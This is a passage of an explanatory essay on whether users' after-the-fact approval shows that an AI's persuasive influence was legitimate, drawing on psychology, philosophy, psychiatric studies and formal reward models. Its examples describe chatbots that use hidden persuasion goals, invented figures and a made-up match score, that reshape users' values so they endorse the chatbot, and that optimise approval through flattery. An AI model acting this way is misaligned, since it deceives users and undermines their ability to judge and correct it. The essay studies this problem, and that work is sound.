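The labels were also general warnings that did not describe what the chatbot had done in that person's conversation. Still, the results suggest that a change in people's opinion of a chatbot is poor evidence that the beliefs it encouraged have changed. For example, someone could tell a researcher that flattery is an unacceptable way to influence her and remain just as sure that her sister owes her an apology.

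### Resentment of a fair influence

Rationalization can make people too willing to approve of an influence, while reactance, the resistance to feeling manipulated, can make them too willing to reject it. Salvi and colleagues attributed the fall in the number of books people kept to reactance.

A woman in Ben's study whose assistant used only accurate figures might learn that it had hidden instructions to persuade her, feel foolish, and rate its method 1 out of 7. The same rating could come from a considered objection to hidden goals, which is what the test is meant to detect, or from such irritation with the researchers that she would briefly give anything a 1.

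People can be wrong when they reject something. In *The right face at the wrong place* by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), people very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted because they had reached them through an incorrect action, and the rejection changed their later preferences. The cause was a mismatch between an intended movement and the actual one, so this isn't evidence of reactance. But it does mean that a confident rejection deserves no more automatic trust than a confident endorsement.

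A researcher can check for general irritation by asking about something that the disclosure gives no reason to reconsider, such as how easy the website was to use. If disclosure lowers that rating too, some of the fall in approval is probably due to irritation. The researcher can also ask what the person objects to, because "It should have told me it was trying to persuade me" is an objection to the method, while "I hate these studies" may express only irritation.

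Discounting every angry answer would be a mistake, though. People are often angry because someone has wronged them, and a researcher who treats anger as bias will conclude that almost any influence is acceptable.

### People who say it didn't work on them

Some people neither approve nor disapprove, because they don't believe the influence affected them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment in which people received increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a placebo pill that they were led to believe would cause palpitations and trembling. The researchers expected them to blame the pill for symptoms that the shocks caused, and so to tolerate stronger shocks. On average, these people accepted four times as much current as the comparison group.

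Afterwards, an interviewer asked 12 of them why they had taken so much. One typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a teenager and might have got used to shocks that way. Only three reported that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The interviewer then explained the whole theory. Participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many others, but not to them. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that participants in his own experiments had reacted in much the same way.

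Some of these people may have been right about themselves, and the theory of how the pill worked may have been mistaken. But the pill instructions had a large effect on the group, so they must have affected many of the people who said they hadn't thought about the pill.

People may even forget that they changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson also report a study by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students discussed busing children between districts to integrate schools. One student in each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued against everyone else. Most students who had supported busing turned against it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, the positions they recalled were, on average, against it. None said that the discussion had changed their position.

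A student who thinks she has always opposed busing sees no change to endorse. An endorsement study can partly prevent this problem by showing people their earlier ratings. Ana might not remember rating "the town should keep its hospital" at 80, but she would have to explain the record. She could still say that she changed her mind for her own reasons.

The endorsement rate depends heavily on how the researcher counts such answers. Suppose that of 200 participants, 90 approve of the influence, 50 disapprove, and 60 say it had no effect on them. The endorsement rate is 45% of all participants, 64% of those who accept that the chatbot influenced them, or 75% if the researcher counts everyone who doesn't disapprove. The study should report denials separately, since a reader who sees only one of these percentages can't recover the others.

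### Whether disclosure fills the gap

A defender of the test can reply that it doesn't depend on introspection, because the debriefing gives people facts they couldn't learn by introspecting. Ana can read the authority's instruction in the debriefing, though she could never have discovered it by examining her own mind.

This works for what the chatbot did but less well for what moved Ana, because the researcher can estimate only a tactic's average effect, as in Ben's study. Ana would still have to guess whether the story of the man who died affected her, probably by asking herself what usually moves a person like her. The shock experiment also shows that people can hear a causal account, find it convincing, and exempt themselves from it.

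A better answer is to ask a question that requires less self-knowledge, such as "Suppose you changed your mind because of the story about the man who died. Would that be acceptable to you?" Ana can answer this without knowing whether the story did change her mind. If she finds every tactic acceptable, assuming it worked, she doesn't need to know how much each one contributed. The objection's first premise is therefore too strong, because a person needs an accurate account of what the influence consisted of, but not a complete causal history of her own opinion.

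The question doesn't remove the problem entirely. People who are sure the story didn't affect them may treat the supposition as if it were about someone else, and answer more generously than they would if they believed it.

### When made-up reasons are useful

Another reply is that rationalization isn't always a defect. Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization Is Rational*, accepts that people invent beliefs and desires that would have made their actions reasonable, then adopt them. He argues that this can be useful, because habits, instincts and social norms also guide behaviour, and these can contain information the person has never put into words. Someone who always takes the long way home might conclude that the short way is dangerous. This belief didn't cause her habit, but if the habit came from a few bad experiences there, the belief may well be true, and she can now use it to advise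 a visitor.

The argument depends on where the behaviour came from. A habit reflects the person's own experience, and a norm may reflect other people's. If the health authority's chatbot gave Ana a preference, that preference reflects what the authority wanted. When she works backwards from it to the belief that small hospitals are unsafe, she may only be recovering the authority's opinion and mistaking it for her own. Cushman's defence is more convincing if the chatbot persuaded her by appealing to something she already cared about, such as a long-standing worry about her father's operation.

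Reasons that people find later can also be good, whatever produced the belief. Ben might learn how far an unbelted passenger travels in a crash, which would give him a good reason to keep his new view. That would support his outcome endorsement but wouldn't excuse the invented review. If he says, "It was fine, because seat belts really do work", the researcher should ask him about the review again.

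### Estimating the bias

Asking again after a few weeks probably helps more with reactance than with rationalization. Irritation should fade, so a rise in approval among people who were angry on the first day would suggest that reactance affected their first answers. Rationalizations may not fade. Strandberg and colleagues still found the changed attitudes a week later, and people who have had three weeks to explain a choice to friends may believe their explanation more firmly than before. If someone gives the same answer both times, that is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

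Comparison groups can show how much people misjudge what changed their minds, as well as how much disclosure changes approval. Suppose 100 people talk to an assistant that uses an invented figure and 100 talk to one that doesn't, and 60 people in the first group change their minds compared with 40 in the second. If the figure didn't stop anyone from changing their mind, it made the difference for about 20 of the 60. If 45 of the 60 say it made the difference for them, more than half of those 45 must be mistaken. The researcher could also ask outsiders to read the transcripts and guess what changed each participant's mind. If participants identify the cause no more accurately than the outsiders do, they are probably guessing too.

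These methods estimate errors across a group. If 60% of participants approve of an influence, and a researcher has good evidence that rationalization adds about ten percentage points, then 50% is a better estimate of how many would approve without rationalizing. But the researcher can't identify which participants approve only because they rationalized, and so can't tell Ana whether she is one of them.

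## When the influence produces the endorsement

Even when a person knows exactly what influenced her and reports it honestly, her approval is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate if the same influence gave her the values she used to judge it.

Suppose Ana had talked to the health authority's chatbot every week for a year. Besides arguing for the merger, it praised people who leave hospital planning to experts and gently mocked people who resent official persuasion. By the time of her debriefing, she believes that authorities should steer residents on matters they don't understand. The authority's instruction would have outraged her a year earlier, but now she reads it, passes the comprehension quiz and says, "That's what a health authority is for."

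Ana approves because she trusts the planners. She gives that as her reason, so she isn't rationalizing. But she trusts them because of the chatbot. Her approval is a manipulated endorsement, meaning that it exists only because of the influence she is judging. A more detailed debriefing wouldn't help, because she already has the facts and is weighing them by a standard the chatbot supplied.

### Williams's critical theory principle

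In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) takes up the political form of this problem by asking what a state that claims authority over people has to offer those it coerces. Superior force isn't enough, because power doesn't justify itself. The people's acceptance may not be enough either, because a state can drill them into accepting its power. Williams therefore defends what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. He thinks the principle applies easily when people at the bottom of a racial hierarchy accept the official reasons for it.

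Ana's chatbot didn't coerce her, so the principle doesn't strictly cover her case, but the reason behind it does. If an influence can create its own approval, people will approve of it whether or not it was legitimate, so their approval is no evidence either way. The more thoroughly an influence changes people's standards, the more they will approve of it, and the less their approval will tell us about whether it was legitimate.

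Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by". A citizen may approve of elections because of what she learned in a state-run school, for example. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Glen Newey describes Williams's counterfactual question of whether the ruled would still accept their rulers' claim to legitimacy if they were not subject to force. Applied to Ana, the question is whether she would approve of the chatbot's methods if it hadn't spent a year talking to her, and she presumably wouldn't.

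Aytac (2021) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is an epistemic criterion. On that reading, it would suit an endorsement study quite well, because a researcher could ask how Ana came to accept the influence without first judging whether it was wrong, which the test was supposed to leave to her.

### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggested that what a child will later welcome limits what parents may do to them now. He called this "future-oriented consent". In a passage that the philosopher Eric Chwang quotes, Dworkin describes parental restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that they were wise.

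A parent's wager that a child will later approve only means something if the parent can lose it. A father who makes his daughter learn to swim may find, twenty years later, that she still thinks he was a bully. If he also raises her to believe that fathers are always right, he removes that risk, and her gratitude is no longer much evidence that the swimming lessons were justified.

In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter proposed a consent condition that she claimed was both necessary and sufficient to justify paternalistic coercion. The person can consent before or after the interference, and it can also be enough that they would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. A debriefing is meant to test something close to that last possibility. Carter excluded consent that the intervention itself distorts, because otherwise brainwashing someone for their own good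 would be justified whenever it worked well enough to make them consent.

It is hard to say when an intervention has distorted someone's consent. Suppose a woman's brothers take away her phone for a month because she is using it to gamble with her savings. At the end of the month she says they were right. The month without gambling changed her judgment, so the intervention produced her consent. But it may have done so by ending a craving that had clouded her judgment, and most people would then trust her later opinion more than her earlier one. An observer applying Carter's exception has to decide whether she was better able to judge the matter before or after the month, and her consent can't settle that.

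According to Chwang, the replies to Carter heavily criticized her account, and the idea of subsequent consent fell out of favour. One alternative gives later consent a smaller role. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interference with people whose decision-making is substantially impaired, using the example of a man stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge. Even if he condemns the interference afterwards, it was justified as long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. But his objection makes it wrong to interfere with him again.

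On this view, a developer can't justify an AI system's influence by showing that users later approved of it, and a later complaint doesn't automatically make the influence wrong. But if a person learns how the system influenced her and says "don't do that to me again," the developer must respect that. She won't say it, though, if the influence has made her unwilling to object.

### Values that someone else installed

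Alfred Mele gives an extreme example of the problem. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, and their dean wants Beth to produce more. He hires brainwashers, who work out which values make Ann so industrious and give Beth the same values without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she endorses it as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in her devotion and Beth is not.

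This is a problem for accounts like Frankfurt's, since Beth wants her desire to work to be the one that moves her. Asking whether she also approves of her approval doesn't help, because the brainwashers could have arranged that too. Frankfurt accepted that people can be responsible for actions that come from a character a manipulator gave them. Mele holds that the history matters, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. Christman's 1991 conditions also exclude Beth if she would have resisted the change had she seen it happening.

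Suppose the dean confesses. Beth might thank him, but she might also be furious. The brainwashers made her love philosophy, but they may not have changed her opinion of deans who manipulate their staff. In that case her endorsement of the outcome is worthless as evidence, but her judgment of the means is still her own. These judgments can be hard to separate, since someone who now values philosophy above everything may think it was worth overriding her consent. Still, the greatest danger to the test comes from influence that changes people's views about influence, as the chatbot did when it taught Ana to look down on those who resent persuasion.

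### Being glad because of what one now loves

Sometimes an event causes people to approve of it without deceiving them or damaging their judgment. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) examines the inference from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did" to "I should do this." The inference seems sound when she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film.

Harman's central example concerns the parents of a deaf baby, who can choose a cochlear implant for him. If they decline it, deafness will shape his character and friendships. They will love the man he becomes and be glad they declined. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable, but that they should choose the implant anyway. She acknowledges that the second claim is controversial. Fewer people would dispute her conclusion in a parallel case, that a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a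 baby should wait, even though she would love the child and never wish it had not been born.

Harman's explanation is that what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. The parents don't yet love a deaf adult with a particular personality, so they can't now rely on a preference that only such love would make reasonable. They would also be glad afterward if they chose the implant, and the girl would be glad if she waited and had a different child. Since they would be glad either way, they can't decide what to do by predicting whether they'll be glad.

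Another of Harman's examples is closer to what an AI system might do to someone's values. In peacetime, she considers joining the Army Reserves. She doesn't mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and it would also make her value being that way. She would then be glad she had joined, but she thinks this is a bad argument for joining.

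Harman thinks later approval can still be good evidence. If she stays in and writes, things will go better, which is both why she should do it and why she'll be glad she did, so her future gladness is good evidence that she should. It isn't good evidence if it would be unreasonable, if it would come from misleading evidence or from love for someone, or if she would be glad only because she couldn't identify with the person she would otherwise have become. Her later paper *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) considers the related worry that parents are unreliable advisers on whether to have children, because they are glad that their own children exist.

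In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace explains why people in this position find it hard to regret the past. A woman who had a child too young now loves the child. Affirming the child's existence commits her to affirming what made it possible, including her decision to conceive. She therefore can't wish, all things considered, that she had decided otherwise, although she can still judge that the decision was a mistake. Wallace thinks many comfortable people are in a similar position, because the projects that give their lives meaning depend on inequalities they deplore.

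Suppose a dating assistant gives two people a near-perfect match score that it made up because the company wants users to go on more dates. They marry and have a son, and ten years later they learn that the score was invented. They can't wish that the assistant had told the truth, since their son would not exist, but they can still say that the company had no business lying to them. Their gladness about how things turned out shows only that they love their son, and that love may also make them lenient about the lie.

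### Milgram's grateful participants

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known case of people approving afterwards of how researchers had treated them. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, Milgram told volunteers he was studying how punishment affects memory and asked them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the screams were acted. Two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

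When Milgram later surveyed his participants, 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part. *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity*, a post on the blog The Dish, reports that 44% said they were very glad and 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over.

Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, examined the participants' written replies in Milgram's archive at Yale. They argue that how happy people were needs explaining more than how few were distressed. In their view, participants were happy because they identified with Milgram's scientific goals, after he had convinced them that they were contributing to something worthwhile. One participant hoped that his efforts had been "somewhat useful".

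The participants filled in the survey well after Milgram had debriefed them, so the debriefing coloured their replies, as the British Psychological Society points out. The Society contrasts the survey with interviews that recorded participants' immediate explanations. Hollander and Turowetz analysed those interviews and conclude that identification with the science doesn't fully explain why people gave the shocks. Their evidence doesn't settle why so many were later glad to have taken part.

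Some participants may have learned that the research was important and sensibly decided that an unpleasant hour was worth it. Others may have wanted to believe something flattering about an hour in which they thought they had tortured a stranger. Milgram, who had deceived them, also told them what their obedience had been for, so he could satisfy that wish. The survey can't separate these groups. Saying they were "glad to have taken part" is also closer to approving of the outcome than to approving of the deception.

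A debriefing can therefore produce an endorsement even when the original influence didn't. In an endorsement study, someone independent of the developer should write the disclosure. The researcher could also give half the participants a plain account of what happened and the other half the same account with a paragraph on the value of the research. If 50% approve after the plain account and 75% after the longer one, the added paragraph raised approval by about 25 percentage points. That increase may be justified, because a good purpose can be a reason to accept a method, but readers should know that it depends on the developer's account of its own purpose.

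### Patients who come to agree with their doctors

Some psychiatrists expect patients admitted involuntarily to be grateful later. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review article, calls this the "thank you" test. It cites an earlier review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

One of the larger studies, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, covered ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 patients three months after admission, and 62.6% of them approved of their admission. But only two-thirds of the patients in the study were interviewed. The approval rate among all patients could be anywhere from about 42%, if everyone not interviewed disapproved, to about 75%, if they all approved. Priebe and colleagues (2010), whose sample seems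 to overlap with this one, found that between 46% and 86% of patients, depending on the country, thought after three months that their admission had been right.

Williams's principle is awkward to apply here. Of the patients interviewed at three months, 152 were still in hospital and so still depended on the people whose decision they were judging. Some may have said what they thought would get them home. Treatment may have led the rest to approve by helping them recover. A man who no longer believes that his neighbours are poisoning him is probably a better judge of his admission than he was at the time, so his agreement still counts for something even though the hospital produced it.

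The ten-country study provides a partial test of whether treatment simply makes people compliant. Of the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved, compared with 64.6% of the others, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If medication alone produced approval, one might expect the opposite. But the patients who were forced may have objected more strongly from the start, and many of the others probably took similar drugs without being forced.

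Patients can also agree that they needed to be in hospital without being grateful for how they got there. In the American MacArthur Coercion Study, Gardner and colleagues (1999) found that about half of the patients who had first denied needing hospital later said that they had needed it, but those who had felt coerced did not generally become grateful. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, reports that two-thirds of patients recognized at discharge that they had needed admission, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. So a treatment that changes how someone sees their illness may leave their opinion of the coercion largely unchanged.

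How staff treat patients seems to matter too. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, describes an English follow-up in which 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year thought their admission had been justified. Patients who had been less satisfied with their first week of treatment were less likely to think so. Good treatment may win people over to a decision they would otherwise have rejected, or people who accept the decision may be easier to satisfy.

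### Regret and approval in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for influence of this kind in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call these distortions disempowerment. In conversations with at least moderate potential, they also used the models to check for signs that a distortion had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

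The two groups reacted differently. People in the first had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators, and most said they still held these beliefs rather than expressing regret. People in the second had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't their own.

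People may find it easier to recognize a mistake after sending a message Claude drafted than after adopting a false belief, because the message gets a response that Claude didn't write. If a woman's partner blocks her number, she has new evidence that she shouldn't have sent it. A man who has come to believe that the police are watching him can treat nearly anything that happens next as confirmation. If he endorses the influence that led him to this belief, that would be a real-life case of manipulated endorsement, because the influence also changed how he interprets the evidence against it.

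The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which someone's beliefs had actually become distorted. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments received a share well below average.

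The contrast partly follows from the definitions. Regret was one of the signs the models used to identify distorted actions, so those users' poor ratings are unsurprising. The models identified distorted beliefs by signs that the user had adopted them, which tends to select people who are still convinced. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so a user who realized her mistake a month later and never returned would still appear satisfied.

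Like the high marks people gave a conspiracy-promoting chatbot before their debriefing, these ratings measure only satisfaction. We don't know how many of the convinced users would have changed their minds after hearing an accurate account. Someone who believes Claude has uncovered a plot against him might think the account was part of the plot.

Sharma and colleagues describe users who had become attached to the AI itself and treated it as a husband or girlfriend, with anniversaries and a shared history. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user was strongly attached. If a researcher asked one of these users whether she minded how the chatbot had won her affection, she would be in much the same position as the couple with the invented score, except that she would be judging the chatbot she loved.

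### A judgment the influence did not touch

The obvious remedy is to count an endorsement only if it rests on beliefs and values that the influence did not produce. This requirement has to concern the standard the person uses to judge the influence, since every endorsement trivially depends on there being an influence to endorse. Beth's anger at the dean would pass if her views on consent had not changed. Ana's approval would fail because it rests on a trust in planners that the chatbot gave her.

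In a debriefing study, the simplest way to check whether a chatbot changed the standards behind people's approval is to record those standards in advance. This avoids relying on people to know what their approval rests on. A week before the conversation, a survey on several unrelated topics could include the question "Is it acceptable for an adviser to hide who it works for?" If participants grow more tolerant of this after talking to the chatbot, and a comparison group who talked to it about gardening does not, the chatbot has probably changed their standard. The researcher should then give their approval less weight.

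A second group could judge the same influence without having undergone it. Suppose 100 people talk to the chatbot, 100 others each read one of those conversations, and both groups get the same disclosure. If 60% of the participants and 45% of the readers find the method acceptable, then taking part in the conversation added around 15 points. The chatbot may have manipulated participants into endorsing its method, but they may also be better informed. They know how hard the chatbot pressed them, and a reader may imagine more pressure than there was.

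Researchers can also ask the same person to judge someone else's case. In *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) asked nine patients with schizophrenia how they would react to another person in a condition like the one described in their own charts. Similarly, Ana could read about a stranger whom a chatbot had steered in the same way on a subject she has no opinion about. If she is indignant about the stranger's treatment but content with her own, her approval probably depends on what the chatbot did to her opinion. However, if the chatbot has changed her views on persuasion in general, she will be content in both cases and the check will not detect that change.

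Harman's observation that people can be glad either way suggests a further experiment. The researcher has the chatbot argue for the merger with a randomly chosen half of the participants and against it with the other half, using the same methods. If 80% in each group are glad of their new opinion, their gladness can't show that the chatbot led them to the better one, because the two opinions conflict. The researcher can also ask each person whether the same method would have been acceptable if used to argue for the opposite conclusion. If 70% accept the method in their own conversation but only 40% accept it for the other side, much of the apparent approval of the method comes from loyalty to the conclusion.

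A judgment could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Harman considers a rule that nobody can justify an action by a fact that depends on performing it. The rule would explain what goes wrong for the fourteen-year-old, whose gladness at having the baby depends on having it. But Harman doubts that it identifies the underlying mistake. Suppose someone ought to do something but would reasonably prefer not to have done it, whichever way she chose. Her preference wouldn't depend on her choice, but it would still mislead her. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. There are certainly people who have believed all their lives that officials may lie to the public for its own good. A chatbot didn't give them that belief, so their approval of its lies doesn't depend on its influence, but one may still think they are wrong.

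### Education and friendship

A strict independence requirement would disqualify people's approval of some of the best influences in their lives. A girl who hates practising scales takes piano lessons for ten years. At thirty, she thanks her teacher, and she judges the lessons with an ear and a love of music that they gave her. Ana's friend Luis has spent twenty years teasing her out of taking offence, and she now judges his teasing with a temperament it helped to form.

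If legitimacy requires independent approval, the pianist's lessons were illegitimate, because she can't give it. That conclusion is hard to believe. If approval is only evidence of legitimacy, disqualifying hers leaves the question open, and we would have to look at other evidence, such as whether the teacher was honest and whether the girl could have stopped.

Someone could defend the girl's approval by asking how the lessons produced it. The teacher relied on her hearing and effort, and she could notice for herself that one phrase sounded better than another, whereas the dean's brainwashers gave Beth nothing to notice. Mele's distinction between engaging a person's capacities and bypassing them fits both cases well. It is harder to apply to a teacher who also used guilt, or a chatbot that mixed statistics about surgery with an upsetting story. A researcher who has to sort those cases by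 hand is labelling tactics again, which the test was meant to replace.

A weaker requirement is that the influence leave people able to reject it. Adults often criticize their schools using reasoning skills they learned there. A pianist may love music and still say that her teacher was cruel. Researchers can look for this ability in groups by comparing an honest assistant with a lying one, as in Ben's study. If people endorse the honest one far more often, their verdicts depend on how the assistant treated them, even if both assistants changed what they value. If they endorse both equally often, they may not have minded lies to begin with, or the assistants may have taught them not to. Their earlier answers about lying, and those of a comparison group, would help to show which.

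A companion chatbot that a woman has talked to every day for five years is harder to assess. Like Luis, it may have changed what she finds funny, rude or unforgivable, but it may also have moved a million other people in the same direction because a company preferred them that way. Researchers can't observe how she would have changed over those years without it. They could use a record of her earlier values to see how far she has moved, but not to determine whether those values should override her current ones.

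## Whose reflective standard should count

When a person's earlier and later values lead to different verdicts on an influence, someone has to choose which standard decides whether it was legitimate. That standard could be the values of the person before the influence, the person after it, a better-informed version of her, or a group of users. It could also be an outside standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

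### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this choice in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system acts step by step and a reward function scores each step. Designers normally use one fixed reward function, which amounts to assuming that people always want the same things. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

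- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the AI.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
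- Rθ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

A person can also score steps that would happen when she is in a different state of mind. For example, a woman who has just quit smoking can say today what she thinks of an assistant ordering her cigarettes next year, even if she will want them by then. So we have to decide which θ scores each step before we can say what the AI should do.

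In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. His scores for a single step depend on which Bob gives them:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

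Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's approval at each moment, Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), over H steps, where θₜ is Bob's state of mind at step t. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). If it does nothing, it gets 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but the conspiracy theories score higher over three (100 to 30), and the gap grows with each further step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run clicks have an objective much like this one.

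The totals over ten steps show how much depends on the choice of judge:

| Who scores the ten steps | AI always shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | +100 |

Defending the last row on the grounds that 800 points is a better life for Bob than 100 assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate his scores. The original Bob could block his ten-step conversion by changing his −100 to −1,000, but the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

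### The person before the influence

Judging by the earlier self automatically satisfies the independence requirement, and it protects Bob as long as he starts with his original views. It also suits people who expect their resolve to weaken. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for a burger, there is a good case for following her earlier instruction.

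But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns what he wants. The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his original views, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the AI has kept him believing conspiracy theories, he will probably repeat his old answer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may encourage the unhealthy thought patterns he came in with.

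The earlier self can also demand changes that the later self has to live with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. He would hate being a poet once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, and he would lose 10 points for every step he spent as a poet.

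### The person after the influence

A debriefing relies on the judgment of the later self, who has been through the influence and may have learned from it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which discusses what AI systems should do when people's moral preferences shift, treats some later preferences as better formed because the person has thought through more cases by then. A teenager who resented her driving instructor's nagging may see the point of it after her first winter on icy roads.

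Bob is the counterexample because, if only his final state of mind counts, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores higher than leaving him alone, even over a single step. He rates the step after his conversion and gives it +100, whereas an unconverted Bob would have given +10 for being left alone. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a chatbot's replies after reading them. Without precautions, this method can reward a chatbot for winning those people over with flattery or by hiding information.

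For the same reason, a developer who trained a chatbot to maximize people's approval after a debriefing could end up rewarding it for manipulating that approval as well as for treating people better.

### Eight objectives, three people

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The table shows what an AI following each rule would do to Bob, Derek and Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad, and wants the AI to nudge her on future tired evenings too. All three people begin in their original state of mind, and the AI plans for more than two steps unless the rule forbids it.

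| Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
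| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they would have changed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Every self, each of whom must do at least as well as without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

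Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they consider either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The last rule, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It allows a course of action only if every possible self gives it at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. The original Bob prefers being left alone to anything else, so the AI may only leave him alone. People often use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot because they want to change, and a rule that gives every self a veto could stop such a system from helping them do so.

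Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, −100 and +10 before and +100 and −100 after. Many people would still want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no formula based only on the scores can recommend both. An endorsement score can't either, since both people approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, and that the problem arises partly because the model leaves things out, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. But they doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant for a system that talks to people about their whole lives.

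These are toy examples with invented numbers. They prove that each rule can fail, not that it often would.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They would let AI systems influence people within several limits, including one they call reflective endorsement. This limit requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole interaction τ, judged from her final state of mind θ_T, to stay within a set tolerance. Her dissatisfaction, written D(τ; θ_T), is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

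The converted Bob passes this test easily, so Kanwal and Tran need their other limits to protect him, including limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. But a cap on change would restrict a good teacher as well as a propagandist. They offer their mathematics as a starting point, and someone would still have to choose how strict each limit should be.

### Standing preferences about change

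People also have views about how they want to change, and these can help when their earlier and later selves disagree. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds. Meta-preferences, like Frankfurt's desires about desires, are about what one's preferences are or should become. A man who wants to be rid of a prejudice has a preference of this kind. Preference-change preferences are about the process by which preferences change. The same man may be happy to lose his prejudice by getting to know his neighbours, but not through subliminal messages.

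Such preferences separate Bob from Diana. On a good evening, Diana might tell the trainer to push her when she is tired, while Bob has never asked anyone to convert him. For Ana, a standing preference might be "Press the facts on me as hard as you like, but tell me who you work for." She could judge the health authority's chatbot by that preference, whatever she now thinks about the hospital. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this kind of preference directly, because its reward functions score the AI's actions, not the change from one state of mind to another.

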